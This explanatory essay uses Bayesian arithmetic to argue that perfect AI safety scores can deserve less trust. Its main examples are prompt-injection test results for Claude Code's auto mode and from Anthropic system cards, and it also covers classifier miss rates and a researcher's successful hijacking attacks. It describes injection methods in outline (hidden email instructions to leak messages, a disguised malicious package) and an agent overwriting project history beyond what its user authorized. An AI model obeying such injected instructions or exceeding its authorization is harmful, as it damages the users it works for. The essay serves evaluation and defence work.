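# Why reported perfect safety scores should lower rather than raise trust

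## What does a reported safety score say, and what does it leave out?

A safety score is a number that a developer or vendor publishes to show how an AI system behaved in testing. Testers run the system on a fixed set of prompts or scenarios (the test suite) and count how often it does something it should not. The score is usually a percentage. When the test consists of attacks, the score is the attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that make the system do what the attacker wants. A perfect score means that testers recorded no failures, and publishers report it as 100% safe or 0% attack success. Safety scores appear in the "system cards" that AI companies release with new models, in product announcements and in security firms' sales material. Buyers and regulators use them to decide which systems to trust.

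A perfect safety score can come from a safe system, an easy or broken test, or a publisher who withholds worse results. The score is the same in each case, so readers have to use the circumstances of the test to judge which explanation is most likely.

### One product, several numbers

Claude Code, made by Anthropic, is a coding agent, an AI model that reads files, runs commands and fetches web pages on a programmer's computer. In its original mode, it asked the programmer for permission before running a command or changing a file. Auto mode hands most of those decisions to software. One component checks what the agent reads for hidden instructions, and a second AI model, called a classifier, allows or blocks the riskier actions before they happen. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced on August 7, 2026 that new sessions on three of the company's subscription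 plans would start in auto mode from August 14. By November 12, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). The safety figures in the August announcement were therefore Anthropic's public justification for no longer asking people to make most approvals.

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in content an AI system reads, and the system may obey them as if its user had given them. For instance, an email that an agent has to summarize might contain invisible text telling the agent to send out the company's internal messages. Anthropic commissioned a firm called Trajectory Labs to test for this, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's description of the tests. Trajectory Labs tested the latest public versions, as of July 17, of Claude Code and OpenAI's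 rival product, Codex. It ran 72 scenarios "held out from Anthropic" ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, in *Claude Code倒计时5天默认自动模式，多花的钱A社自己掏*, reports that Trajectory Labs tuned the attacks on an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and left that model out of the test. It reports that the attacks succeeded against Codex 5.83% of the time (42 of 720) in its comparable automatic-review mode and 19.03% of the time (137 of 720) in full-access mode. With Claude's auto mode off and no extra protection in its place, the attacks still succeeded against the newest Claude models only 0.09% of the time on average.

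A separate study compared the classifier with people. Anthropic recruited 1,053 paid professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding tasks. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the command shown in one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous one and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it ran nothing dangerous. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of them (89%). The classifier stopped 800 that the testers had let through, the testers stopped 6 that the classifier let through, and 110 got past both. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate did not change with session length.

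Anthropic also studied real use by taking sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged, from accounts that had opted in to data use. It had an AI model grade them again for how severe the harm was and how clearly the user had asked for it. Severity ran from 0 (overwriting a temporary file) through 7 (deleting records from a live database) to 10 (irreversible harm across a company). At 7 or above, 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval contained a harmful action that the user had not clearly requested, compared with 2.4% of the sessions in auto mode. Manual approval had the higher rate at every severity level the company checked. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with testers because users pick their own mode, and those who choose manual approval may do riskier work. Both percentages also leave out any session that the monitoring failed to flag.

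Anthropic has also reported less flattering figures. Apollo Research, an AI safety firm, planted synthetic attacks in records of real coding sessions, and Anthropic used the results to strengthen the classifier. On new attacks that Anthropic could not see, the classifier's miss rate then fell from 12% to 7%. It caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Anthropic warned against reading 7% as the miss rate on ordinary traffic, because Apollo had built the attacks to find weak points. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, covers the March 2026 version. That version let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped what its user authorized, a figure Anthropic called "the honest number." It also let through 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, and it blocked 0.4% of harmless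 actions.

Soon after auto mode became the default, the security researcher Johann Rehberger successfully attacked it in three or four of five runs for each of three variants, The Next Web reported in *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*. According to Rehberger's paraphrase, Anthropic replied that auto mode exists for convenience, that its classifier works on a best-effort basis, and that the feature is "not a security guarantee."

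### How all of them can be true

Put on one scale, as the share of cases that went wrong with auto mode on, the results run from nothing to most of them:

| Measurement | What the testers counted | Went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs | Attempts to hijack the whole product through hidden instructions | 0 of 720 for each model |
| Flagged sessions | Real sessions with severe harm that the user had not clearly requested | 2.4% |
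| Apollo Research, after fixes | Synthetic attacks aimed at the classifier's weak points | 7% |
| Paid testers | Plainly dangerous commands, with only the classifier in the way | 116 of 1,053 (11%) |
| Anthropic staff sessions, March version | Real actions that overstepped the user's instructions | 17% of 52 |
| Rehberger | Runs of attacks built for this product | 60–80% |

The zero and the 11% look the hardest to reconcile. A hidden instruction does damage only if the model follows it and the safeguards then fail to block the resulting action. The study with paid testers started with the dangerous command already on the screen, so it tested only the second step. Trajectory Labs tested both steps together, and the model alone stopped nearly every attack. A rate of 0.09% is two successful attacks in 2,160 attempts, if each of the three models faced the whole suite.

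Now suppose the classifier missed 11% of the attacks that fooled the model. The combined success rate would be 0.0009 × 0.11, or about one in 10,000, and the expected number of successes in 720 attempts would be 0.07. A classifier that misses one dangerous command in nine would then record a clean zero on this test more than nine times in ten. Take the classifier away altogether, and a model with a 0.09% rate would still record zero in 720 about half the time. The arithmetic treats the two obstacles as independent, which is probably too kind, since an attack good enough to fool the model may be better than average at fooling the classifier. But it does show where the credit belongs. The zero is mostly evidence that these models resist these attacks, and only faintly evidence about auto mode. (Even for the models, 720 failed attempts leave room for a true success rate of up to about 0.4%.)

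Rehberger's 60–80% measures how often attacks he built for the current product worked, not the chance that a typical malicious web page succeeds. Trajectory Labs averaged over 72 scenarios, using attacks prepared on an older model. A low average over one set of attacks doesn't rule out a reliable attack outside that set, and a real attacker needs only the reliable one.

The classifier may well have improved between March and August, but the drop from 17% to 11% doesn't measure that improvement, because the August test was also easier. The August commands were plainly dangerous, while many of the March cases depended on how broadly to interpret a vague instruction. In one, a user had told the agent to "clean up" some proposed changes, and the agent took this as permission to overwrite the project's history. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified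 the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it.

The commissioned test still had merits. The scenarios were held out from Anthropic, so the company could not have trained its models on them. This guards against contamination, the exposure of a system in training to the test items or close copies of them. The attacks were tuned on an earlier Claude model, which should, if anything, have made them more dangerous to Claude than to Codex. There is also evidence that the zero did not come from a defective test, one that passes safe and unsafe systems alike. The standard precaution is a known-bad control, in which testers run a system they know to be unsafe to show that the test can catch failures. Codex was not chosen for that role, but its 42 and 137 failures similarly show that the attacks could succeed.

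Willison, who has long warned about prompt injection in coding agents, accepted that auto mode is better than asking people to click OK every few steps, but he wanted more independent confirmation of the reported zero. He also described an attack that uses a malicious software package disguised as an ordinary part of a project's setup, and he did not see how any version of auto mode could stop it.

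### The parts of a score

A reader needs seven facts to interpret a published percentage: the version of the system tested, the test suite, the number of attempts, the grader, the pass rule, who chose the test and who paid for it. Changing any of the first five can change the percentage even when the underlying model stays the same. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 has an example of nearly every one.

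The version includes any safeguards around the model. In a test of web browsing, 3.70% of attacks succeeded against Opus 5 with extended thinking and without safeguards, with successes in 11 of 129 scenarios. With auto mode on, no attacks succeeded in any of the 129. The Decoder ran the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, but Opus 5 reached zero only with auto mode on, and two other Claude models, Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5, also reached zero with it on. Versions also go out of date. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* describes release 2.1.246 on August 26 and release 2.1.322 on November 12, so a customer in the autumn was no longer running the off-the-shelf software that Trajectory Labs used in July.

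A safety score covers only what its test suite tests. Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks "can provide a false sense of security," because a model may handle familiar patterns and fall to new ones. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, similarly sees the company's results as progress in blocking specific cases of a problem that he thinks nobody can prevent in general. An agent can also pass a test because it never opens the poisoned page, so Anthropic chose environments for its browsing test in which the agent always sees the attack. Anthropic retired an older benchmark, Agent Red Teaming, after its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. Results lose information when they cluster near the top of a scale, which is called a ceiling effect, and a test that no longer separates the leading systems is called saturated.

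The number of attempts matters because attackers can try again. On the benchmark that replaced Agent Red Teaming, an attacker had a 0.2% chance of succeeding against Opus 5 in one attempt and a 2.0% chance within fifteen.

The pass rule, which defines what counts as a failure and how failures are added up, can make an even larger difference. In a coding test, an automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Against Opus 5 with extended thinking and without safeguards, it succeeded in 0.56% of attempts, roughly 45 out of 8,000, and those successes were spread across 13 scenarios. A company could truthfully report that the model resisted more than 99% of attacks, or that a persistent attacker broke about a third of the scenarios by succeeding at least once in each. The choice of rule can also change whether a safeguard appears to help. When Anthropic added its scanner for hidden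 instructions to another model, Claude Mythos 5, the share of successful attempts fell from 0.45% to 0.41% while the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11, though chance may explain both changes.

The grader is the person, rule or AI model that decides whether each response counts as a failure. In the browsing test, a program inside each environment checked whether the injected instruction had taken effect. In the study with paid testers, the vendor only had to log a click. An AI model graded the flagged sessions, which required judging severity and consent. A grader that overlooks failures makes the score look closer to perfect, and readers can't detect this from the final percentage.

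Who chose the test and who paid for it affect which attempts take place and which results the public hears about, but not what happens in any one attempt. Anthropic designed the browsing test and paid for the one by Trajectory Labs. A tester whose client hopes for a good result has some reason to deliver one. The client may also practice selective disclosure, publishing or withholding results according to how they look. Anthropic has published the 17%, the 11% and the 7% as well as the zeros, which counts in its favor, but outsiders cannot check that the list is complete.

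## When does a perfect score lower trust?

A perfect score can lower trust in two senses. It may reassure a reader less than a score with one or two failures would, or it may leave the reader less confident in the system than before the score came out. The first requires only a small chance that the test doesn't work. The second also requires that unsafe systems be more likely than safe ones to be given a test that doesn't work.

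Both results come from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. The reader compares how likely the evidence would be if the system were safe with how likely it would be if the system were unsafe, then shifts belief toward the explanation that makes the evidence more likely. This calculation has to account for the test as well as the system. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) makes a similar point about safety cases, the structured arguments that developers write to justify releasing an AI system. Belief that a system is safe depends both on what the developer claims and on how much confidence the supporting argument deserves.

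### A test that may not work

Suppose a system is either good and fails 1% of items, or bad and fails 10%, and the reader initially thinks these are equally likely. The 100-item test suite has a 90% chance of being sound and recording every failure, and a 10% chance of being defective and passing the system regardless of what it does.

On a sound test, a good system gets through a single item with probability 0.99. If the items are independent of one another, it gets through all 100 with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 0.366. For a bad system the figure is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or 0.00003. On a defective test, either kind of system is certain to score perfectly. With d for the chance of a defective test and n for the number of items, the chances of a perfect score are:

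- Good system: d + (1 − d) × 0.99ⁿ = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.366 = 0.429
- Bad system: d + (1 − d) × 0.9ⁿ = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.00003 = 0.100

Bayes' rule turns these into the probability that a system with a perfect score is good:

P(good | perfect) = P(good) × P(perfect | good) / [P(good) × P(perfect | good) + P(bad) × P(perfect | bad)]

Both starting probabilities are 0.5, so they cancel and leave 0.429 / (0.429 + 0.100) = 0.81. The perfect score raises the reader's confidence from 50% to 81%.

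Now suppose the test records two failures instead. Only a sound test can record a failure, so the reader learns that this one works. There are 4,950 ways to choose which two of the 100 items the system fails, and the chances of exactly two failures are:

- Good system: 0.9 × 4,950 × 0.01² × 0.99⁹⁸ = 0.166
- Bad system: 0.9 × 4,950 × 0.1² × 0.9⁹⁸ = 0.0015

Confidence is then 0.166 / (0.166 + 0.0015), or 99%. The same working for other results gives:

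| Failures in 100 items | Confidence that the system is good |
|---|---|
| 0 | 81% |
| 1 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 99% |
| 3 | 91% |
| 4 | 48% |
| 5 | 8% |

A perfect score here justifies less confidence than three failures but more than four. At these failure rates, a perfect score justifies less confidence than a single failure once more than about one test in 3,800 is defective, which is far below 10%. At that level the difference is too small to matter, because confidence is above 99.9% either way. It starts to matter as defects become more common. If 1% of tests are defective, a perfect score gives 97% confidence.

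A longer test makes the problem worse. A good system should fail about five of 500 sound items, so its probability of passing them all is only 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.0066. The chance of a perfect score is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.0066 = 0.106 for a good system and 0.100 for a bad one, and confidence that the system is good is 0.106 / 0.206, or 51%. About 97% of perfect scores at this length would come from defective tests, which carry no information about the system. As the number of items grows, confidence after a perfect score rises to a peak of 86% at 44 items and then falls back toward 50%.

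The probability that the system is good never falls below 50%, though. In this example, good and bad systems face defective tests equally often, and a good system is always more likely than a bad one to pass a sound test, so a perfect score must be at least slight evidence that the system is good.

### Witnesses who all agree

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, analyzed the same effect outside AI. They modeled repeated measurements that all point the same way, with a small chance of a hidden failure that makes the measurements agree whatever the truth is. Their first example is a Roman pot from either Britain or Italy. A laboratory test for a trace element in British clay is wrong 30% of the time, so the laboratory repeats it. But 1% of pots come from makers who added the element during production, and these test positive 90% of the time wherever they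 were made. Confidence that the pot is British peaks after five positive results in a row. After that, each additional positive result makes it more likely that the element was added, and confidence falls back toward its starting point of 50%.

Their police line-up example works the same way. Gunn and colleagues took the accuracy of witnesses from an experiment in which people watched a simulated crime and then tried to pick out the culprit. When the culprit was in the line-up, witnesses missed him 48% of the time, so a guilty suspect has a 52% chance of being picked. When the culprit was absent, 80% of witnesses picked somebody anyway, so an innocent suspect in a line-up of six has a 13% chance of being picked. Gunn and colleagues then assumed that 1% of line-ups are biased, perhaps because the suspect looks conspicuous or the staff steer the witness, and that each witness in a biased line-up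 picks the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not.

If a suspect is initially as likely to be guilty as innocent, confidence in guilt peaks at about 94% after three unanimous witnesses, then falls as more agree. If only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, confidence peaks after five witnesses, and ten who agree are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

In the pot and line-up examples, confidence falls back only to its starting point because the hidden failure is equally common whichever answer is true. Half the adulterated pots are British, and innocent and guilty suspects face biased line-ups equally often. Gunn and colleagues point out that if 80% of the adulterated pots were British, confidence in a British origin would settle at 80% instead. By the same reasoning, if 80% were Italian, a long enough run of "British" results would leave an expert 80% sure that the pot was Italian.

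### When unsafe systems get the weaker tests

Defective safety tests may well be lopsided in this way. A developer who cuts corners on a system may also cut corners on its test, and a publisher who withholds poor results creates a similar imbalance. Suppose bad systems face a defective test 20% of the time and good ones 5% of the time, with everything else as before. On 500 items, the chances of a perfect score are:

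- Good system: 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0066 = 0.056
- Bad system: 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.9⁵⁰⁰ = 0.200, since 0.9⁵⁰⁰ is practically zero

If a reader began 50% confident that the system is good, a perfect score should lower that confidence to 0.056 / (0.056 + 0.200), or 22%, so the reader should now think the system is probably bad.

With the same defect rates, the probability of a perfect score on a 100-item test is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.366 = 0.398 for a good system and 0.200 for a bad one, so confidence that the system is good rises to 67% after a perfect score. A perfect score raises confidence on tests shorter than 184 items and lowers it on longer ones. As the test grows, confidence approaches 20%, the share of defective tests that belong to good systems.

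Whether confidence falls doesn't depend on where the reader started. It falls exactly when a bad system is likelier than a good one to score perfectly:

d(bad) + (1 − d(bad)) × 0.9ⁿ > d(good) + (1 − d(good)) × 0.99ⁿ

If good systems face a defective test 5% of the time, a perfect score on 100 items lowers trust only if bad systems face one more than about 40% of the time, which is a hard condition to meet. On 500 items, the threshold drops to 5.6%.

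Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, used a model of software safety to show that a perfect test record can lower confidence. In the model, an expert judges whether a protection system fails less than once in 1,000 demands. Part of the evidence is a series of tests, in which an "oracle" (the equivalent of a grader) decides whether the system behaved correctly. In one case, the expert's confidence falls from 99.6% to 66.8% after the system passes all 17,921 tests.

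The expert in this case initially gives the oracle about a 0.6% chance of being faulty. After so many passes without a single failure, that chance rises to 47%. The expert also believes that a faulty oracle probably goes with a mistaken specification, the document that sets out what the software should do, and that software built to a mistaken specification is likely to be worse. Without that link, a faulty oracle would only mean a wasted test. With it, the expert has more reason to doubt the specification and the system too. Developers of AI systems could have the same problem if one misunderstanding of what counts as harmful shaped both the training and the grading.

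Littlewood and Wright used numerical search to find beliefs that produce results like this, assuming that a faulty oracle passes everything. They took no position on whether real experts hold such beliefs. Their case proves that a rational reader can lose confidence after a flawless test, but it doesn't show how often one should.

### Gelman's objection

The statistician Andrew Gelman raised a related objection to the line-up result in a blog post also titled *Too good to be true*. He didn't believe a news report's summary that as more witnesses agree, the chance that they are right falls until it is no better than a random guess. He suspected the conclusion of "leaning heavily on some independence assumption in their model," and he found no data on police line-ups in the paper. He thought the mathematics was interesting and had some relevance to real problems, but he was disturbed by how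 readily people assumed that it described particular real situations.

Gelman is right about the most important number. Gunn and colleagues took their witness error rates from an experiment, but they assumed that 1% of line-ups are biased and that a witness at a biased line-up has a 90% chance of picking the suspect. The "random guess" is also an assumption, since confidence returns to 50% only because the model starts there. Gunn and colleagues acknowledged that real bias varies in degree and that police might run the procedure properly for some witnesses and badly for others. They used only two levels of bias because they lacked the data to model more.

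In 32% of the DNA exonerations in the United States that involved a mistaken identification, different witnesses wrongly picked the same person, according to the Innocence Project's *DNA Exonerations in the United States*. Because these are all cases that went wrong, they can't be used to estimate how often witnesses who agree are mistaken. *Estimating the proportion of guilty suspects and posterior probability of guilt* tested a statistical method for estimating the chance that an identified suspect is guilty. The method's estimates were too high when line-ups were biased, because witnesses chose the suspect too often and with high confidence. The kind of bias Gunn and colleagues describe can therefore pass for strong evidence, but we still lack a figure for how often it occurs in police work.

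Gunn and colleagues had better evidence for another of their examples, which concerns cryptography. Software often checks whether a large number is prime by repeating a test that lets a non-prime through at most a quarter of the time. Enough repetitions should in theory reduce the chance of a mistake to 2⁻¹²⁸. Using Google's data on memory errors, they estimated that a program kept in ordinary memory for a month has about a 2.6 in 10 trillion chance of being altered by a stray error so that it accepts every number. More repetitions can't reduce that risk, which is more than 2⁸⁰ times the intended one. The argument still assumes that a single flipped bit can do this damage, but it uses a measured rate of memory errors.

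The worked example about AI tests is open to Gelman's objection on the same two grounds, independence and missing data. It treats 500 items as independent chances to fail, but test suites often contain many prompts built from the same template, and a system that handles one will probably handle the others. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies a standard correction for this. If prompts come in families of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 between results within a family, the suite carries only about 29% as much information as the same number of independent prompts, so 500 items count as roughly 147.

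That change alone reverses the result in the lopsided example. A perfect score on 147 independent items raises confidence from 50% to 57%, whereas a perfect score on 500 independent items lowers it to 22%. A good system that passes one prompt in a family tends to pass them all, so a perfect score is less surprising and gives less reason to suspect the test.

The advantage of a near-perfect score over a perfect one holds up better, but only if the test is large. With the original 10% chance of a defective test and 147 effective items, a perfect score gives 75% and a single failure gives more than 99.9%. The same correction leaves the 100-item test with only 29 effective items, and there a perfect score gives 84% and a single failure 59%. An isolated failure is reassuring only if a bad system would almost certainly have failed many more items.

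The example also assumes that a defective test catches no failures. Gunn and colleagues note that if a compromised measurement still carries a little information, confidence falls and later recovers as results accumulate. If a defective safety test catches one failure in 50, a perfect score on 500 items in the lopsided example cuts confidence to 41% instead of 22%, and a perfect score on 2,000 items raises it to 90%. Long clean runs are most worrying when the fault in the test would hide every failure.

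The 5%, 10% and 20% are all invented, but there is evidence that defective scoring exists. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined R-Judge, a benchmark in which AI models read records of what an agent did and decide whether it acted unsafely. Of its 571 records, 52.7% are labeled "unsafe." A program that answers "unsafe" every time gets a perfect score on the share of unsafe records caught. The benchmark's headline measure combines that share with the share of alarms that are correct, and on it the same program outranks five of the 21 real models in the comparison. This finding is a reason not to put the chance of a defective test at zero, but it doesn't establish how common defective tests are, either overall or for safe and unsafe systems separately.

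Because of Gelman's objection, the 22% can't be read as a fact about AI safety scores. To conclude that a particular perfect score should lower confidence, a reader needs some reason to think that this developer, if its system were unsafe, would be more likely to have used a test that couldn't detect the problem.

### When a perfect score is good news

The suspicion disappears if the test is demonstrably sound. With no chance of a defect, a perfect score on the original 100 items gives 99.99% confidence, and no other result gives more. Kaur makes this case with a smaller difference between systems, comparing harm rates of 1% and 0.5% on 520 prompts. That is the size of AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests. If the two systems are equally likely at the start, Kaur's figures imply 93% confidence that the tested system is the safer one after a clean run, and 87% after one failure.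 A single failure still favors the safer system because either system would normally produce more than one.

Kaur's ordering reverses, however, if the same calculation includes a large enough chance that the test is defective. Once more than about one test in 160 is defective, one failure is more reassuring than a clean run. At a 10% chance, confidence after a clean run drops from 93% to 61%. Citing a clean run as strong evidence is therefore reasonable only after someone has checked the test.

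The natural check is to run the test on a known-bad system as a control. In the original example, such a system should fail about ten of the 100 items on a sound test and none on a defective one, so even one recorded failure shows that the test is sound and raises the reader's confidence from 81% to 99.99%. Kaur argues that without such a reference a clean result "cannot be weighed at all," and adds that testers also need to know how often their procedure would fail an acceptable system. However, a control shows only that the test can catch failures in the control system. The test may still miss a new system's failures if that system recognizes that it is being tested and behaves differently.

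A perfect score is also less suspicious when a good system would almost never fail. Derek Abbott, who co-wrote the line-up paper, gave an example in *Overwhelming evidence?* (2016), a University of Adelaide press release. If a suspect had held all the witnesses hostage for a month, you would expect them to agree on who the kidnapper was, so their agreement would be no reason to doubt them.

If we divide both failure rates in the lopsided example by 100, a good system fails one item in 10,000 and a bad one fails one in 1,000. A good system now passes 500 sound items 95% of the time and a bad one 61% of the time. The chances of a perfect score are 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.951 = 0.954 for a good system and 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.606 = 0.685 for a bad one. A perfect score raises confidence that the system is good from 50% to 58%, while a single failure cuts it to 16%. Bad systems still face defective tests four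 times as often as good ones, but a perfect score now justifies more trust than either a near-perfect score or no score.

With these lower rates, a perfect score would reduce confidence only on tests of more than about 18,000 items, compared with 184 in the original version. In both versions, the turning point comes when a good system should have recorded just under two failures, so the expected number of failures matters more than the length of the test.

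Littlewood and Wright prove that failure-free testing can't weaken the most extreme claim, that a system never fails, whatever the reader thinks of the oracle. Such a system is certain to pass whether the test is sound or broken, so no rival explanation can make a pass more likely. Absolute claims can still be hard to believe, because a reader may have given them very little credence to begin with. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* gives the example of a claim that a deployed system poses no cyber-risk whatsoever, and notes that confidence in the argument for so strong a claim may be relatively low.

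Trajectory Labs recorded zero failures for Claude Code, and this result has both features that make a perfect score good news. The attacks had worked against Codex, and even with auto mode off, the newest Claude models would be expected to fail less than once in 720 attempts. The perfect score is therefore no reason to trust these models less.

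## How much can zero failures prove?

Even a sound, honestly reported test can't show that a system never fails. Zero failures rule out only failure rates above a certain level, which depends on how many independent trials the testers ran.

### The rule of three

If a system fails each independent trial with probability p, it passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians reject any p that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest p they can't reject makes (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05, so:

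p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If n trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is close to 3/n for large n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. This shortcut is called the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand brought it to doctors' attention in 1983 in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it for groups of more than 30 patients in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). They wanted to remind surgeons, who were then claiming zero mortality in their series of endoscopic operations, that a complication can be possible even if it hasn't happened yet. A surgeon with 100 operations and no deaths could still have a death rate of 3%.

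For the 720 failed attacks on each Claude model in auto mode, the formula gives an upper bound of 0.42%. The true rate may be far lower. The probability that it lies below 0.42% depends on what the reader believed before the test, so it isn't necessarily 95%. If the reader started by treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, the expected rate after 720 clean trials is 1/722, or 0.14%. The Jeffreys prior, another standard way to represent ignorance, halves that to 0.07%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that supposedly neutral starting beliefs can give conflicting results, and that a cautious upper bound may backfire in later calculations. The paper argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative," and so recommends using all the real information available.

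### 720 attempts or 72 scenarios?

Trajectory Labs made its 720 attempts by running 72 scenarios ten times each. A language model's output is partly random, so ten runs of one scenario can end differently. But the task, the tools and the hidden instructions stay the same. A model that recognizes the trick once will probably recognize it again, so the later runs add little evidence beyond the first.

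If the scenario completely determines the outcome, its ten runs count as one, so the test has only 72 independent trials and the upper bound is 4.1%. Kaur's correction for families of similar prompts also covers partial correlation between runs. If runs of the same scenario have a correlation of r, the effective number of trials is 720 / (1 + 9r). A correlation of 0.1 gives 379 effective trials and a bound of about 0.8%, while 0.5 gives 131 trials and a bound of about 2.3%. You can't estimate r from a perfect score, because you need some failures to see whether they cluster.

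Successful attacks clustered in Anthropic's computer-use test of Claude Opus 5, in which the model operated a desktop through its graphical interface. An automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios. About 15 of the 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in the same scenario. If each success had been equally likely to occur in any of the 14, the chance that all would occur in the same one would have been about one in 11 quadrillion.

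If the testers had left that scenario out, they would have recorded 0 successes in 2,600 attempts. Treating those attempts as independent gives an upper bound of 0.12% on the attacker's success rate, yet the attacker succeeded 7.5% of the time in the missing scenario. Treating each of the 13 remaining scenarios as a single trial gives a bound of 21%, which much better reflects how little those scenarios could show about a fourteenth.

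The 4.1% for Trajectory Labs' test can also be read, without any assumption about repeated runs, as the upper bound on the share of similar scenarios in which at least one of ten attempts would succeed. This reading still assumes that the 72 scenarios are independent of one another, which is doubtful if one team built them using the same few techniques. On the same basis, Opus 5's zero in 129 browsing scenarios gives an upper bound of 2.3%.

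### From rates to numbers of failures

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies a model's failure probability by the expected number of queries to estimate how many failures its users will see. Applied to upper bounds, the same multiplication gives the largest number of failures that a clean record leaves plausible:

| Independent trials without a failure | 95% upper bound | Expected failures per million exposures at that rate |
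|---|---|---|
| 72 | 4.1% | 41,000 |
| 720 | 0.42% | 4,200 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3 |

Two systems with very different failure rates can both pass a small test. Suppose one system fails once in 1,000 exposures, where an exposure is an occasion when the system meets an attack like those in the test. It has a 49% chance of a clean record over 720 independent trials, while a system that fails once in 100,000 exposures has a 99% chance. Over a million exposures, you would expect about 1,000 failures from the first system and 10 from the second, though reaching a million exposures would take far more than a million ordinary requests.

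A single attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Over 100 attempts, a 1% chance per attempt becomes a 63% chance of at least one success, and even a 0.42% chance per attempt becomes 34%.

Measured attack success rates often rise more slowly over repeated attempts than they would if each attempt were independent. On the prompt injection benchmark that Anthropic now uses for tool use, one attempt against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If attempts were independent, the success rate within fifteen attempts would be 38%, but the measured rate was 20.0%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the single-attempt rate was 0.5%, which predicts 7.2% within fifteen attempts, and the measured rate was 5.5%. This happens because some scenarios are much easier to break than others, and extra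 attempts at a hard one achieve little. Assuming independence can also underestimate the risk, because a capable attacker learns from failed attempts.

### Zero in one setting, 79% in another

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, contains one of the most striking zeros in the company's reports. In coding, an automated attacker supplied by the security firm Gray Swan had 200 attempts to refine its attack on each scenario and never succeeded, even without safeguards. The same card has these results for other settings:

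| Setting | Attempts allowed | Success rate per attempt | Scenarios broken at least once | Scenarios broken with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, with or without extended thinking | 200 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Computer use, with extended thinking | 200 | 17.8% | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Computer use, without it | 200 | 20.0% | 85.7% | 64.3% |
| Web browsing, without it | 10 | 0.49% | 2.83% | 0.77% |

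On a fourth test, which covered tool use, attackers had a 14.8% chance of success within 100 attempts. Extended thinking raised that chance to 21.7%, and Anthropic could not explain why. A company could therefore have truthfully advertised a 0% attack success rate for a model that an attacker could hijack in more than half of the computer-use scenarios, even with safeguards on.

The zero result for coding is also weaker evidence of safety than 200 attempts per scenario might make it seem. If the February suite had 40 scenarios, like the July suite, the upper bound on the share of scenarios an attacker could break is 7.2%.

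In Anthropic's original computer-use test, the attacker had a 0% success rate against both Opus 4.6 and its predecessor, Opus 4.5, with extended thinking. Anthropic concluded that the test was no longer informative and worked with Gray Swan on a stronger attacker, which broke 78.6% of the scenarios for both models. The earlier zero was accurate, but only for the original attacker. Anthropic expects real attacks to succeed less often than the stronger attacker, which it optimized against Claude in simplified scenarios where the model could always find the hidden instruction.

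Zeros became rarer in the model-only results published in July. The attacker broke 13 of 40 coding scenarios against Opus 5. Against Opus 4.8, which is newer than Opus 4.6, it broke 23 when the model used extended thinking and 38 when it didn't. The July attacker had already practiced on the same scenarios against earlier models, so these results don't establish that the models became easier to attack. In computer use, the attacker broke one of 14 scenarios against Opus 5 and seven against Opus 4.8 with extended thinking. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of a later system card, reports a further improvement in resistance to prompt injection.

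### Attackers don't choose at random

The upper bound applies to future cases only if they effectively come from the same pool as the tested ones. That assumption may be reasonable for accidents during ordinary use, but an attacker can look for the worst case in the pool or bring one from outside it.

Suppose that one attack in 10,000 works every time and the rest never work. A test of 720 attacks drawn at random has only a 7% chance of including one that works. The average success rate is 0.01%, so an upper bound of 0.42% is correct. But no bound on the average rules out the possibility that an attacker could find a working attack, succeed with it every time, and publish the method for others to use.

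Anthropic argues that its tests give attackers unrealistic advantages. Attackers in the tests can optimize directly against the scenarios and try many times, whereas real attackers usually don't know exactly how a customer has set up the system, and each attempt increases their risk of detection. This is a good reason not to read 78.6% as a forecast of real-world losses. The argument is weaker for a widely sold product, since an attacker can subscribe and build attacks for it, as Rehberger did.

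### A billion hours of testing

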